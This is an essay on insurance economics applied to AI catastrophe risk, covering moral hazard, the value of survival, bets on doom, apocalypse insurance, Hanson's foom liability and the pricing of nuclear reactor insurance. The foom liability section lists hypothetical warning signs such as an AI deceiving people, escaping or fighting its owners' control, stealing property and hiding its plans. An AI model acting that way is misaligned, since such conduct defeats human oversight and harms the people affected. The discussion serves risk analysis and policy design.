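Researchers can still get evidence from smaller failures and from tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) examines how to organise this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It predicted that early safety cases would rely mainly on tests showing that a model can't do certain dangerous things, which is reasonably close to testing a sprinkler. As models become able to do those things, the developer has to argue instead that they won't cause serious harm. It is much harder to confirm that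 a model able to carry out a cyberattack will never do so, in any situation it may meet, than to confirm that a less capable model fails when asked to.

### When insurance weakens prevention, and when it helps

A household with full cover has less reason to buy a sprinkler, because the insurer will bear the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. The blog Healthcare Economist summarises Ehrlich and Becker's analysis, in which insurance has two opposite effects on prevention. It makes prevention less valuable by narrowing the gap between the good and bad outcomes. But it also gives the customer a new reason to take precautions if the insurer can see them and lowers the premium in return.

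Suppose the household pays $670 a year for full cover. If the insurer charges the same with or without a sprinkler, the household has no financial reason to buy one, though it may still want to avoid the danger and upheaval of a fire. If the insurer halves the premium for homes with sprinklers, the household saves $335 a year and should be willing to pay up to that amount for one. Without insurance it would have paid up to $401, so in this example even a well-designed discount leaves the household with slightly less incentive to buy a sprinkler.

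When the loss is likely, the result reverses. At a 50% chance of losing the house, the household would pay at most $68,800 to halve the risk if it were uninsured. If it had full cover at a price equal to the expected loss, halving the risk would cut its premium from $200,000 to $100,000, so it should pay up to $100,000. Insurance encourages prevention in this case because the household no longer fears spending the money and losing the house as well.

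AI developers have a weak incentive to spend on safety even without insurance. As *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) explains, developers who don't bear the full risk of their systems may move money from safety to performance to improve their chance of being first. Cheap liability cover that ignored their precautions would weaken the incentive further, but cover priced on precautions that an insurer could check would strengthen it, at least for harms small enough for an insurer to pay.

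Rules can also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which one company builds a general-purpose system and specialists adapt it for particular uses. In this model, weak safety rules that apply only to the specialists can make the final product less safe than having no rules, while suitable standards for both the company and the specialists improve its safety and performance. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason not to assume that every extra requirement adds protection.

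### Nations without an insurer

A country usually can't buy insurance against war or disaster from a company. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, ask how such a country should divide its money between prevention and loss reduction. They imagine an island that floods every second year. Six-foot dikes would reduce that to one year in six, and fifteen-foot dikes to one year in eleven. The island can also stockpile food in dry years for flood years.

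Dikes make floods less frequent, so an island with dikes can set aside less food each dry year. To have 100 extra pounds of food in a flood year, an island without dikes must set aside 100 pounds each dry year. With six-foot dikes, it has five dry years to build the stockpile and needs to set aside only 20 pounds in each. With fifteen-foot dikes, it needs to set aside only 10 pounds a year.

Now suppose separate ministries manage the dikes and the stockpile. If the stockpile ministry makes flood years as comfortable as dry ones, the dike ministry sees no harm left to prevent. Dikes would still reduce spending on food, but that saving would appear in the stockpile ministry's accounts, so the dike ministry ignores it and builds nothing. Ihori and McGuire call this "self-inflicted moral hazard" because the country that neglects prevention also bears the consequences. They conclude that governments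 tend to give too much attention to coping with disasters and too little to making them less likely. They argue that the problem persists even when each addition to the stockpile does less good than the last.

The model describes an incentive but doesn't measure how real governments divide their budgets. It also fits some AI risks better than others. A government could plausibly rely on backup systems to cope with AI-enabled cyberattacks and so neglect prevention. But if no stockpile could make up for the damage from a catastrophe, a ministry of prevention could hardly overlook the remaining harm.

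Ihori and McGuire add that allies have trouble sharing the work. One country's protection can benefit the others, so in some of their cases one country pays for everything, its ally contributes nothing, and the paying country is no better off than it would be alone. Both can gain if one specialises in prevention and the other in loss reduction.

### Could safety work make the eventual damage worse?

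In the examples so far, prevention at worst wastes money, but Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that AI safety measures could do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks a bystander for chalk, which would improve her grip enough to get her higher but not to the top. The bystander should refuse, because a fall from four feet breaks a few bones and a fall from higher up may kill her.

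Their argument about AI has the same four premises:

1. A serious AI failure will happen. By this they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be at its first failure, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at that first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make matters worse.

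If all four are true, people should not provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to precautions such as locking a door or sterilising a scalpel, which don't make burglars or scalpels more dangerous later. AI safety work may be different because it can keep a system in use, and attract money to it, while the system becomes more powerful.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose that without safety measures AI fails early and kills 1 million people, and that with them a later failure would kill 10 million. If the later failure is certain, the measures lead to 9 million more deaths. If they bring the chance of any failure below 10%, they save lives on average. Fire protection would also seem unwise if every house were certain to burn and each year's delay made the fire bigger.

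Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt the reply that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. As control nears perfection, each further improvement is also harder to make, while causing damage takes no precision. And if safety and danger grow at about the same pace, even a brief lapse could be disastrous.

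These points make perfect safety unlikely, but in the example above the measures need only get the risk below 10%. Perfection becomes necessary only if the possible damage grows without limit. Cappelen and colleagues think it might, since a powerful AI could do worse things than kill everyone. But they concede in a footnote that if the damage has a maximum, their argument applies only until the climber reaches a height from which a fall could be fatal, because after that a later fall is no worse than an earlier one and she will have lived longer.

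Another reply is that the first failure is the wrong thing to count. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If only the village can be saved, saving it is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack much bigger. They answer that AI catastrophe isn't certain in the way this example requires, and that saving people along the way might bring the catastrophe forward. They also accept that such cases need careful judgement about the whole course of events, which is a large concession because their argument's comparison rests on the first failure.

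They accept ordinary measures to reduce losses, such as an antiviral against a virus that an AI system is about to release, but doubt that such measures could cope with the largest disasters. Their best counterexample to their own argument is a set of handles fixed to the cliff. The handles help the climber go higher, but she can also grab them as she falls, so they may be worth fitting even if they lead to a fall from higher up.

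In a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter points out that some of the most worried people actually want a pause in development. The third premise doesn't apply to a pause, which is more like asking the climber to come down than giving her chalk. Another commenter, who develops alignment methods and takes the criticism seriously, observes that companies are rushing ahead without any promising method. If they will keep going regardless, withholding safety work won't limit the risks they take.

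It is also unclear what anyone should do if the argument is right. One option is to let small accidents happen early and use them to win support for a ban, and *AI Survival Stories* suggests that campaigners should use accidents this way when they occur. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, agrees that an accident is more likely than calm reflection to bring about a ban, but she sees serious problems with planning for one. A regulator who went easy on safety so that an accident would happen would be using its victims as a mere means. The accident would have to be bad enough to cause a ban but not to threaten humanity, and nobody could arrange that reliably. Some dangers may also give no warning. Before a financial crisis, banks can grow more fragile for years while still absorbing every shock, and widespread reliance on AI could weaken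 institutions similarly.

The argument is therefore strongest against safety work that mainly makes a more powerful system acceptable to customers. It gives little reason to cut spending on containment, incident response or the ability to stop.

### Smoke alarms, building codes and fire brigades

If AI safety work is mostly prevention, the natural comparison is spending on fire safety. Households and towns pay to make fires rarer and less harmful, even though they don't expect one in any given year.

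A smoke alarm is a better model for AI safety spending than an insurance policy. It pays nothing after a fire, though people still buy one hoping never to hear it. It doesn't stop a fire from starting, but it makes a death less likely by waking people while they can still get out. An alarm is useful only if it sounds early enough for people to act and they know what to do. Monitoring AI systems in use is the closest equivalent, and it has the same weakness. Detecting a dangerous system would achieve little if its developer couldn't shut it down.

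Building codes make builders take precautions that mostly benefit other people. The builder chooses the wiring and sells the house, and the buyer, who can't see inside the walls, lives with the risk. AI developers are in a similar position to builders, so codes are a good model for required testing and safeguards. They are a poor example of household prudence, though, because the law doesn't leave the choice to the household.

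A fire brigade mainly reduces the damage to a house that is already burning, and it prevents the fire from spreading to the house next door. This gives a town a reason to pay for the brigade jointly, since a household that paid only for its own protection would ignore the benefit to its neighbours. The same reasoning applies to AI safety work, whose benefits also go to people who didn't pay for it.

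The comparison with fire protection therefore preserves the point that spending can be justified even if the loss is unlikely, and it correctly describes what safety work does. Like the insurance comparison, it doesn't show whether that spending should be modest. It makes the need for evidence more obvious, because people trust alarms and fire codes after long experience of seeing them work. However, after a house fire, the rest of the town can send help and rebuild the house, whereas extinction would leave no one to do so.

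## What is left of insurance if nobody survives to collect?

The household in the worked example would pay up to $804 a year for a policy with an expected payout of $400, because a dollar is worth five times as much to it after a fire as before one. After extinction, a dollar would be worth nothing to anyone, which removes the reason to pay the $400 as well as any loading above it.

To adapt the earlier algebra, let p be the chance of extinction and set the utility of extinction to zero. A policy with premium m that promises a payout s after extinction gives its buyer an expected utility of (1 − p) × u(w − m) + p × 0. The payout s does not appear in this expression because nobody would be alive to spend it, so every dollar of premium leaves the buyer worse off. This holds whether p is 1 in a million or 1 in 2. A seller could promise a trillion dollars for a premium of one dollar and never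 lose money. The columnist Matt Levine (2025) makes the same point about lawsuits in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, where he observes that if AI wipes out humanity, there is nobody to sue, so nobody pays.

### What survival is worth

People can still pay for a better chance of surviving. The same kind of calculation that produced the $804 gives the most a person would pay for it.

1. Without protection, the person's expected utility is (1 − p) × u(w).
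2. Spending x to cut the chance of extinction by a small amount d changes it to (1 − p + d) × u(w − x).
3. For a small payment, u(w − x) is roughly u(w) − x × u'(w), where u'(w) is the utility of one more dollar.
4. The two expected utilities are equal when x is roughly d × u(w) / [(1 − p) × u'(w)].
5. If p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, and x is roughly d × u(w)/u'(w).

The ratio u(w)/u'(w) is the value of a statistical life. It is large when life is much better than death and the person would hardly miss the last dollar. At the $10 million that US policymakers use, cutting a person's risk of death by half a percentage point is worth 0.005 × $10 million, or $50,000. If 200 people each paid that much for that cut, they would spend $10 million and save one life on average. The figure describes how people trade money against small changes in risk, and it doesn't imply that anyone would agree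 to die for $10 million.

The choice of zero for utility matters here, though it didn't for the house. The household would still pay $804 if the same number were added to its utility before and after a fire. But the survival formula uses the whole of u(w), so u(w) has to measure how much better it is to be alive with that wealth than to be dead. The logarithms in the fire example can't measure this, because their zero point depends on the unit of money. Survival would be worth about $6.6 million to a household with $500,000 if its wealth were counted in dollars, and about $8.9 million if it were counted in cents.

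One solution is to pick a level of resources at which life would be no better than death. Suppose a person has $2 million in lifetime resources, including future earnings, and logarithmic utility that reaches zero at $13,476, a level chosen to make survival worth exactly $10 million. The table shows what this person would pay to eliminate a risk of extinction.

| Risk removed | Risk × $10 million | Most the person would pay | Share of resources |
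|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $50,000 | $49,400 | 2.5% |
| 1% | $100,000 | $97,500 | 4.9% |
| 5% | $500,000 | $442,000 | 22% |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $787,000 | 39% |
| 50% | $5,000,000 | $1,836,000 | 92% |

The simple multiplication works well up to about 1%. Beyond that it overstates the payment, because each further dollar is harder to give up. At 50%, the calculated payment is more than the person has.

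If the person counted only money, a 0.5% chance of losing $2 million would be an expected loss of $10,000. They would pay almost five times that to avoid the risk. They would pay the extra because they value being alive for more than the money they own, which is not why the household would pay extra for fire cover. The effect of wealth also differs. A richer household accepts a smaller loading on its fire policy, but if this person's resources doubled to $4 million, the value of survival would more than double, to about $22.8 million.

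The results are sensitive to what survival would be like. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a whole society, in which a planner would give up at least 70% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction from AI. That is much more than the 39% in the table, partly because survivors in the model can expect indefinite prosperity. If extra consumption loses value faster than it does under logarithmic utility, the planner either refuses to build the technology or would give up almost everything to avoid the risk. There is no market price that could show which of these assumptions is right.

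### Goods that money cannot replace

People face a smaller version of this problem whenever they might lose something that money can't buy back. In *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, Cook and Graham (1977) worked out how a rational person would treat these "irreplaceable" goods. Their examples include family snapshots, a pet, good health, and the life of a spouse or child. Even an object with a market price may qualify. Suppose a woman inherits a brooch that she could sell for $200 and replace for $500. She may value it somewhere in between. If a thief took it and an insurer paid her $500, she would spend the money on something else.

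Cook and Graham measure a good's value to its owner in two ways. The ransom is the most the owner would pay to avoid losing it for certain, and the compensation is the least that would make up for the loss. For a replaceable good, both equal its price. For an irreplaceable good that people value more as they get richer, the compensation is larger than the ransom, and it may be infinite when the good is someone's life.

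Their result about insurance follows from one rule. If a policy costs exactly its expected payout, a buyer should add cover until an extra dollar is worth as much after the loss as without it. With a house, the buyer reaches that point at full cover. But losing an irreplaceable good can make someone much worse off without making money any more useful, and then extra money does little good.

Suppose that, at every level of wealth, being healthy is as good as being sick with twice the money. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is then worth the same to a healthy person as to a sick one with equal wealth. Someone with $500,000 would insure against medical bills and lost earnings, but not against the loss of health itself, even at a price equal to the expected payout. Yet the same person would pay up to $250,000 to avoid an illness that was otherwise certain, and about $3,470 to lower the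 chance of illness by one percentage point.

Cook and Graham point out that a household would want life insurance on each member equal to that person's net financial contribution plus the cost of a funeral. For a dependent child, that amount is negative, so the household should bet against the loss, with a contract that pays them if the child lives and charges them if the child dies. Parents who would spend everything they have to keep a child alive may therefore have no reason to insure the child's life, so their insurance doesn't show how much the child is worth to them.

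Cook and Graham's formula values protection as the amount of insurance a person would buy at a price equal to the expected payout, plus any loss of wellbeing that remains after the insurance pays, converted into dollars. For a house, the insurance makes up the whole value. People would buy no insurance against extinction, so the whole value is in the loss of wellbeing, and the formula reduces to u(w)/u'(w). Refusing to buy a policy that pays after extinction is therefore not evidence that people don't mind the risk.

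### Whom life insurance protects

Life insurance is only an apparent exception. People pay for money that arrives after their own death because it protects a partner or children against the loss of the insured person's income, much as a fire policy protects them against the loss of the house. Cook and Graham's theory extends to this case, which is the subject of a follow-up paper, *Insurance and protection of irreplaceable commodities* (*Economics Letters*, 1979).

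A single person with nobody to support would do better with an annuity than with life insurance. An annuity pays an income for life and leaves nothing behind, so the buyer gives up money that would be useless to them after death and gets more to live on. The company can make this trade because it outlives its customers and can use what they leave. No company would outlive humanity, so none would pay people today for the wealth left after extinction.

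Heirs also affect what people will pay to stay alive. Feldman (1997), in *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time*, analysed a standard model in which a person divides income between consumption, life insurance and precautions. He found that the value of life in this model has "a strong negative connection with altruism", which he regarded as a serious flaw in the measure. In the example above, survival is worth 5 units of utility, or $10 million. If the person has children and values the money the children would inherit at 2 units, death is a loss of only 3 units, and the value of a statistical life falls to $6 million.

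This consolation disappears if the children die too. To reduce a risk of extinction, the same parent would pay at a rate of at least $10 million, and probably more, since they also want their children to live. Values that economists infer from ordinary risks, such as those of dangerous jobs, may therefore understate what parents would pay to prevent extinction.

### Bets that pay in advance

Money may be useless after the end of the world, but it can be paid beforehand. The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) paid $100 up front in a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects badly designed AI to destroy humanity. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the earth on that date.

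*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500 on the same date. Colbourn has less than four years before he must pay back double, compared with almost 13 for Yudkowsky.

These bets give the pessimist money to enjoy before the world ends, but they do little of what insurance does. Yudkowsky needed Caplan's $100 no more than usual when he received it, and he would have received it whether or not the world was going to end. A household could at least save an advance payment to use after a fire, but nobody would be alive to use one after extinction.

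The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how the first bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Caplan largely agreed, and described the bet as mainly one that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030. Colbourn's terms amount to a real interest rate of about 19% or more. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate should do that instead, however likely they think the end of the world is.

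This makes it hard to infer beliefs from the terms. Suppose someone cares only about average returns and would normally give up $1 today for $1.02 in a year, after inflation. They should accept Yudkowsky's side if they think the chance of the world ending by 2030 is above about 35%. If they would insist on $1.05, a chance of about 6% is enough. Yudkowsky also said that the bet did not reflect a strong view about the odds. He had noticed that Caplan always won his bets, and wanted to use that record to keep the world going. Cook and Graham similarly suggest that sports fans' bets may depend on how much they care about the result as well as on the odds.

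Caplan argues that people who take AI doom seriously should borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and he says he has never met one who claims to. This is a good objection to someone nearly certain of doom within a few years, but a weak one to someone who thinks the chance is 10%. On Colbourn's terms, that person would expect to repay $450 for every $250 borrowed, a real interest rate of almost 16% a year, and would have to live with the debt in the nine cases out of ten where the world survives.

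The lender also has to trust the borrower, who expects the world to end and so may not keep enough money to repay the debt. The borrower could set aside the full repayment as security, but would then have less to spend during the bet than if they hadn't bet. One of Caplan's commenters thought the main uncertainty was whether either party would remember to settle in 2030.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a market in which nobody needs to collect after a disaster. *Refuge Markets* describes a refuge in a mine with years of food and about 80 residents. Most would be hunter-gatherers and technicians, but some places would go to amateurs. Investors would trade tickets for these places, along with tickets to a matching holiday resort. Some tickets would be valid only after a particular event, such as the US and Russia breaking off diplomatic relations. If the refuge ticket then rose in price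 compared with the resort ticket, that would suggest traders expected the event to lead to a disaster.

A refuge ticket keeps its value until close to the end because it might save its owner's life. As Hanson notes in *Compare Refuge, Resort*, its price would also reflect less relevant worries, such as whether the holder could arrive in time and whether the managers would honour the ticket. The larger problem for AI is that a ticket is valuable only if the refuge works. If traders thought a hostile AI system would find everyone in the refuge, the ticket would be nearly worthless however likely they thought the disaster was, so its price would not measure the risk of the scenario that worries people most.

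### Apocalypse insurance

Under "apocalypse insurance", AI companies would also have to pay before the disaster. An ordinary liability policy would not work, because an insurer could sell cover against extinction for almost nothing, knowing that it would never have to pay. Each company would instead pay everyone whose life it put at risk, and would owe more if its conduct were more dangerous. If the risk were small enough and the payment large enough, both sides could gain.

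If a statistical life is valued at about $10 million, a company that exposed Americans to an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of death would owe each of them about $100. The total for some 340 million people would be $34 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. If the chance were 1 in 100, the company would owe each person $100,000, or $34 trillion in total. No company could pay that, so the scheme would in effect ban the most dangerous projects.

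This proposal is more likely to be useful than a bet, because it would make safety cheaper for the developer than recklessness. But it works as a tax on danger, since it affects risk by changing the developer's behaviour and not through the money people receive. Its name is misleading because nobody gets anything after a loss.

The main obstacle is that the company would pay according to a probability that nobody can measure. Each person would be owed $500,000 if a court accepted the median surveyed researcher's 5%, but only $1 if it accepted the 1 in 10 million that one of Chappell's commenters suggested. Companies would have a strong incentive to argue for the lower probability, and nobody could correct the amount after an early payment.

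Consent is also a problem, because a person can avoid a dangerous job by turning it down but can't avoid the risk of extinction by refusing the payment. If the risk is high, Cook and Graham's compensation may be infinite for some people, and any one of them could block every project if everyone had a veto. Without a veto, a government would have to impose a price, and people would be paid for a risk they never accepted. Future generations could neither agree nor be paid.

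Companies might also offer to pay with a share of the wealth that their AI systems create. That would cost them nothing in advance, and the money would arrive only if everything went well. People would again have a promise that is worthless in the event of extinction.

### Foom liability

Hanson's other proposal, in *Foom Liability*, does wait for harm, but for harm smaller than extinction. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, its goals change without its owners noticing, and it becomes powerful enough to kill everyone. Hanson thinks there would be many near misses for every such disaster, such as a system trying and failing to escape its owners' control. Since people would survive a near miss, a court could make the owner pay for it. The threat of large payments would encourage owners to take precautions that also prevent the worst case.

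Owners would be liable even if they had been careful, as they are for harm from dynamite or pet tigers. They would also need insurance to prove that they could pay. Hanson sets the damages at D = (M + H) × F^N. H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, and F is a multiplier greater than one. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
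- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from others

Hanson leaves M and F for others to choose. With M at $1 million, H at $5 million and F at 2, the owner would owe $6 million for an accident with none of the signs, $48 million with three of them, and about $1.5 billion with all eight. An owner who expected such bills would have a strong reason to stop a system that had begun to deceive people. Yudkowsky, who is usually pessimistic about policy, said he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

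The penalty for a near miss should depend on how often near misses happen compared with disasters. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm for which no court could recover damages, an expected loss of $100 million. If it also has a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss, a $10 billion penalty for each one would make the owner face that expected loss in full. If near misses were as rare as disasters, the penalty would have to be $1 trillion, which no owner could pay either.

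Hanson's argument therefore depends on many detectable near misses. The scenario gives some reason to doubt this, since a system that is good at hiding its plans may leave no evidence until it is too late. Owners would also have a reason to hide near misses, because reporting one could cost them billions. But even an imperfect penalty could prevent some disasters if owners learn of at least some failures and those failures can be proven in court.

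A reply to Hanson with the same title, *Foom Liability*, proposes that the most ambitious AI companies carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author first thought this was close to a total ban, but came to prefer it to a pause because whoever had to pay would want to study the risks carefully. LawAI, a legal research organisation, favours extra damages when an AI system causes modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. Under both proposals, payment follows a survivable accident, and they address extinction risk by encouraging prevention.

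### Catastrophes with survivors

If a catastrophe leaves survivors, money can still be valuable to them, perhaps more than before. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI catastrophe halves everyone's income. With logarithmic utility, a dollar would be worth twice as much to the survivors as it is today. It would then make sense to pay about 2 cents now for each dollar of help they would receive, even though the expected payout is only 1 cent, just as it makes sense to pay more for fire insurance than its expected payout.

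Finding someone who can pay is much harder. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $10 trillion, about 60 times what US home insurers collected in premiums in 2024. The developer would go bankrupt, no plausible policy would cover the claims, and most of the victims' families would get little. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* adds that once the possible damages exceed what a company could pay, the company has no financial reason to care whether they grow further. For example, a developer that could lose at most $100 billion would lose the same amount whether a million people died or a hundred million.

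Investors could put up some of the money beforehand. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens, to cover losses too large for ordinary insurers. A government could also borrow or tax to help the victims, as it does after a flood. Either method works best if the disaster leaves most of the economy intact. If it destroys farms, power stations and hospitals everywhere, survivors could not buy goods that nobody can produce, and stockpiles of food and medicine would be more useful than a payout.

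The lack of insurance for such disasters can also make prevention more valuable. Cook and Graham repeat an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a community without fire insurance finds it worthwhile to spend $12,000 a year on a fire engine that prevents one $10,000 fire a year. If the residents could pool their losses, the engine would be worth only $10,000 a year to them. They would pay the extra $2,000 to avoid the risk of a fire ruining their own household. The same argument supports paying more than the expected loss to prevent an AI catastrophe that would ruin some people and spare others.

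Even if people survive, they may be unable to collect compensation. LawAI notes that a sufficiently disruptive harm could leave no functioning legal system to enforce a claim. People might also survive but permanently lose control to AI systems, an outcome that the survey of AI researchers grouped with extinction. They would still have a use for money, but there might be no court able to order payment and no government able to raise the funds.

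## How do insurers price and reduce dangers that have no loss record?

An insurer can price a fire policy by counting the fires in its records of past claims, which insurers call an actuarial base. No such record can ever exist for human extinction caused by AI, because no one would be left to write it. Anyone who counts such extinctions will find zero, whether the danger is large or small. So the obvious objection to the insurance comparison is that any price for protection against AI extinction would be invented.

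Insurers have sold cover against several dangers they had little experience of, including nuclear accidents, large cyberattacks and terrorism. Some of their prices proved reasonable, but others were badly wrong.

### Which risks can insurers cover?

Insurers look for much the same features in any new risk. The table compares house fires, ordinary AI accidents (such as a customer-service system promising refunds it shouldn't) and extinction on these features.

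| Usual condition | House fires | Ordinary AI accidents | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar policyholders | Millions of homes | Many firms, with very different systems | One humanity |
| Mostly independent losses | Yes, apart from storms and wildfires | Only partly, since firms share the same few models | Everyone loses at once |
| A definite, measurable loss | Yes | Usually, sometimes after a lawsuit | Nobody left to measure it |
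| A loss the buyer doesn't choose | Yes, apart from arson | Partly, since precautions vary widely | Partly, since developers decide what to build |
| A chance that insurers can estimate | Long records | Short records that soon go out of date | No record |
| A largest loss the insurer can pay | Yes, with reinsurance | Only with a cap | No |
| A premium that buyers will accept | Yes | For limited cover | No, since the payout is useless |

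Extinction fails nearly every test of insurability, and better data would fix only one of those failures. Even if an insurer knew that the chance of extinction was exactly 1%, it would still have a single customer and no way to pay the claim.

Ordinary AI accidents fall in between. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest that by 2030 insurers could offer a large firm billions of dollars of cover for its AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight). The group includes people from insurers, universities and AI companies. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

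One obstacle is that many policyholders may suffer losses at the same time. Three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could hit thousands of policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million, so that it expects $100 million of claims a year. If the losses are independent, claims will be between $70 million and $130 million in roughly three years out of four. If the losses all come from one shared model that fails once in a hundred years, the insurer pays $10 billion in that year and nothing in the other 99. Expected claims are the same, but the insurer must now always have $10 billion available. If investors want 5% a year for putting that money at risk, premiums must rise by $500 million a year, five times the expected claims.

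Records of AI accidents also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so last year's claims come from much weaker systems. Insurers may also struggle to tell careless firms from careful ones. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from different companies' comparable models, the results varied widely, apparently because the companies' safeguards differed. An insurer that couldn't see such differences would charge every firm the same price and attract the careless ones.

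### Setting a price anyway

When engineers have few accidents to count, they can often count the failures that lead to one. They list the ways a boiler could burst, estimate how often each valve and gauge fails, and combine the estimates. This works only if the list of failures is nearly complete. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes nuclear insurers doing this kind of modelling and sending specialist engineers to inspect plants.

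Insurers often estimate losses from large cyberattacks by writing out a scenario and adding up the claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) collects several such estimates. Scenarios from 2019 put insured losses in the US at $23.8 billion, and a 2023 model put the once-in-250-years loss at $30 billion. Other studies estimated about $1 trillion in damage to the whole economy over five years. Scenarios are more useful for estimating how much an attack would cost than how often one will happen.

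Insurers also charge more when they are unsure. Trout suggests that this protects them from the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is the one who most underestimated the loss. Suppose three insurers estimate the expected annual loss on a new risk at $700,000, $1 million and $1.3 million, when it is actually $1 million. If each charges its own estimate, the buyer chooses the cheapest, and that insurer loses $300,000 a year on average. An extra charge for uncertainty offsets that loss. A society deciding what to spend on AI safety isn't bidding against anyone, so this reason for paying more doesn't apply to it.

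An insurer's simplest protection is to cover less. If its policy pays at most $500 million, it doesn't need to know whether the worst accident would cost $5 billion or $5 trillion. It can also exclude the causes of loss it fears most.

Cyber insurers have done well with these methods. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion respectively, yet the industry's cyber claims came to only 32.4% of premiums that year. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers price large cyberattacks fairly well, though he notes that exclusions and low limits helped. These good results are weaker evidence than they seem, because an insurer that charged nothing to cover a once-in-250-years disaster would still have about a 96% chance of getting through ten years without one.

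Life insurers model epidemics and came through the COVID-19 pandemic fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. Trout concludes that insurers price a danger competently if they know they are exposed to it, even when they are very unsure of the odds, but fail badly with dangers they haven't considered.

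### One accident in 400 reactor-years

Trout's best example is nuclear power. US utilities largely refused to build reactors unless they could get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped operators' liability to the public after an accident, required them to carry insurance, and committed the government to covering the largest losses. Insurers pooled their money to provide the private insurance.

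*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) claims that nuclear insurers estimated roughly one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000. According to Trout, the insurers' estimate turned out to be within the right order of magnitude and the government's did not. If so, people with money at stake estimated the risk better than the official experts did, even with hardly any accidents to learn from.

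The 1 in 400 comes from Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a consultants' report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The consultants didn't get the number from an insurer. They worked backwards from premiums, and their calculation for property insurance went like this:

1. In 1981 the commercial pool charged between $1 million and $1.75 million a year to insure a reactor for $300 million.
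2. About 30% of that went on expenses, and the consultants assigned 75% of the rest to the largest losses. This left between $525,000 and $919,000 a year.
3. Dividing by $300 million gives an annual chance of between 1 in 571 and 1 in 327.

They did a similar calculation for liability insurance. After adjusting for refunds and for interest on the premiums, they settled on a probability of about 1 in 400, with a range from 1 in 750 to 1 in 200. The premiums of two mutual insurers, which their policyholders own, were consistent with probabilities from 1 in 64 to 1 in 2,173. One of these mutuals could bill its members after an accident for up to 14 times the annual premium, so it hardly needed to know the probability in advance.

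The original evidence is weaker than Trout's summary of it. The premiums date from two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, so the insurers had already seen the kind of event they were pricing. The 75% in the second step also depends on that accident, because it comes from comparing the loss at Three Mile Island with all the pool's losses up to 1980. Trout writes that nuclear pricing was remarkably accurate "at least as early as the 1970s", but the consultants mention only one estimate from before the accident. It was a 1973 attempt to infer a probability from liability premiums, and it gave 1 in 1,700, less than a quarter of their own estimate. The consultants doubted the 1973 method, so that figure is poor evidence too.

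The 1 in 400 and 1 in 20,000 figures also describe different events. In his longer paper, Trout treats the 1 in 400 as the frequency of damage to a reactor's core, but the consultants were estimating the chance of a very large insured loss, similar to one that would permanently close a reactor. The 1 in 20,000 was the chance of a core melt in the government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which assumed that accidents causing major damage to the plant were much more common than the ones it examined. Chernick and colleagues called the results "not strictly comparable". They thought that the study might be biased and that their own model of premiums might be wrong.

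Different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap, though. The study's figures imply that liability insurance for a reactor should have cost about $12,700 a year, even if every core melt led to the maximum claim, but the average premium was $380,000. Either the insurers didn't believe the study, or they charged a lot extra in case it was wrong.

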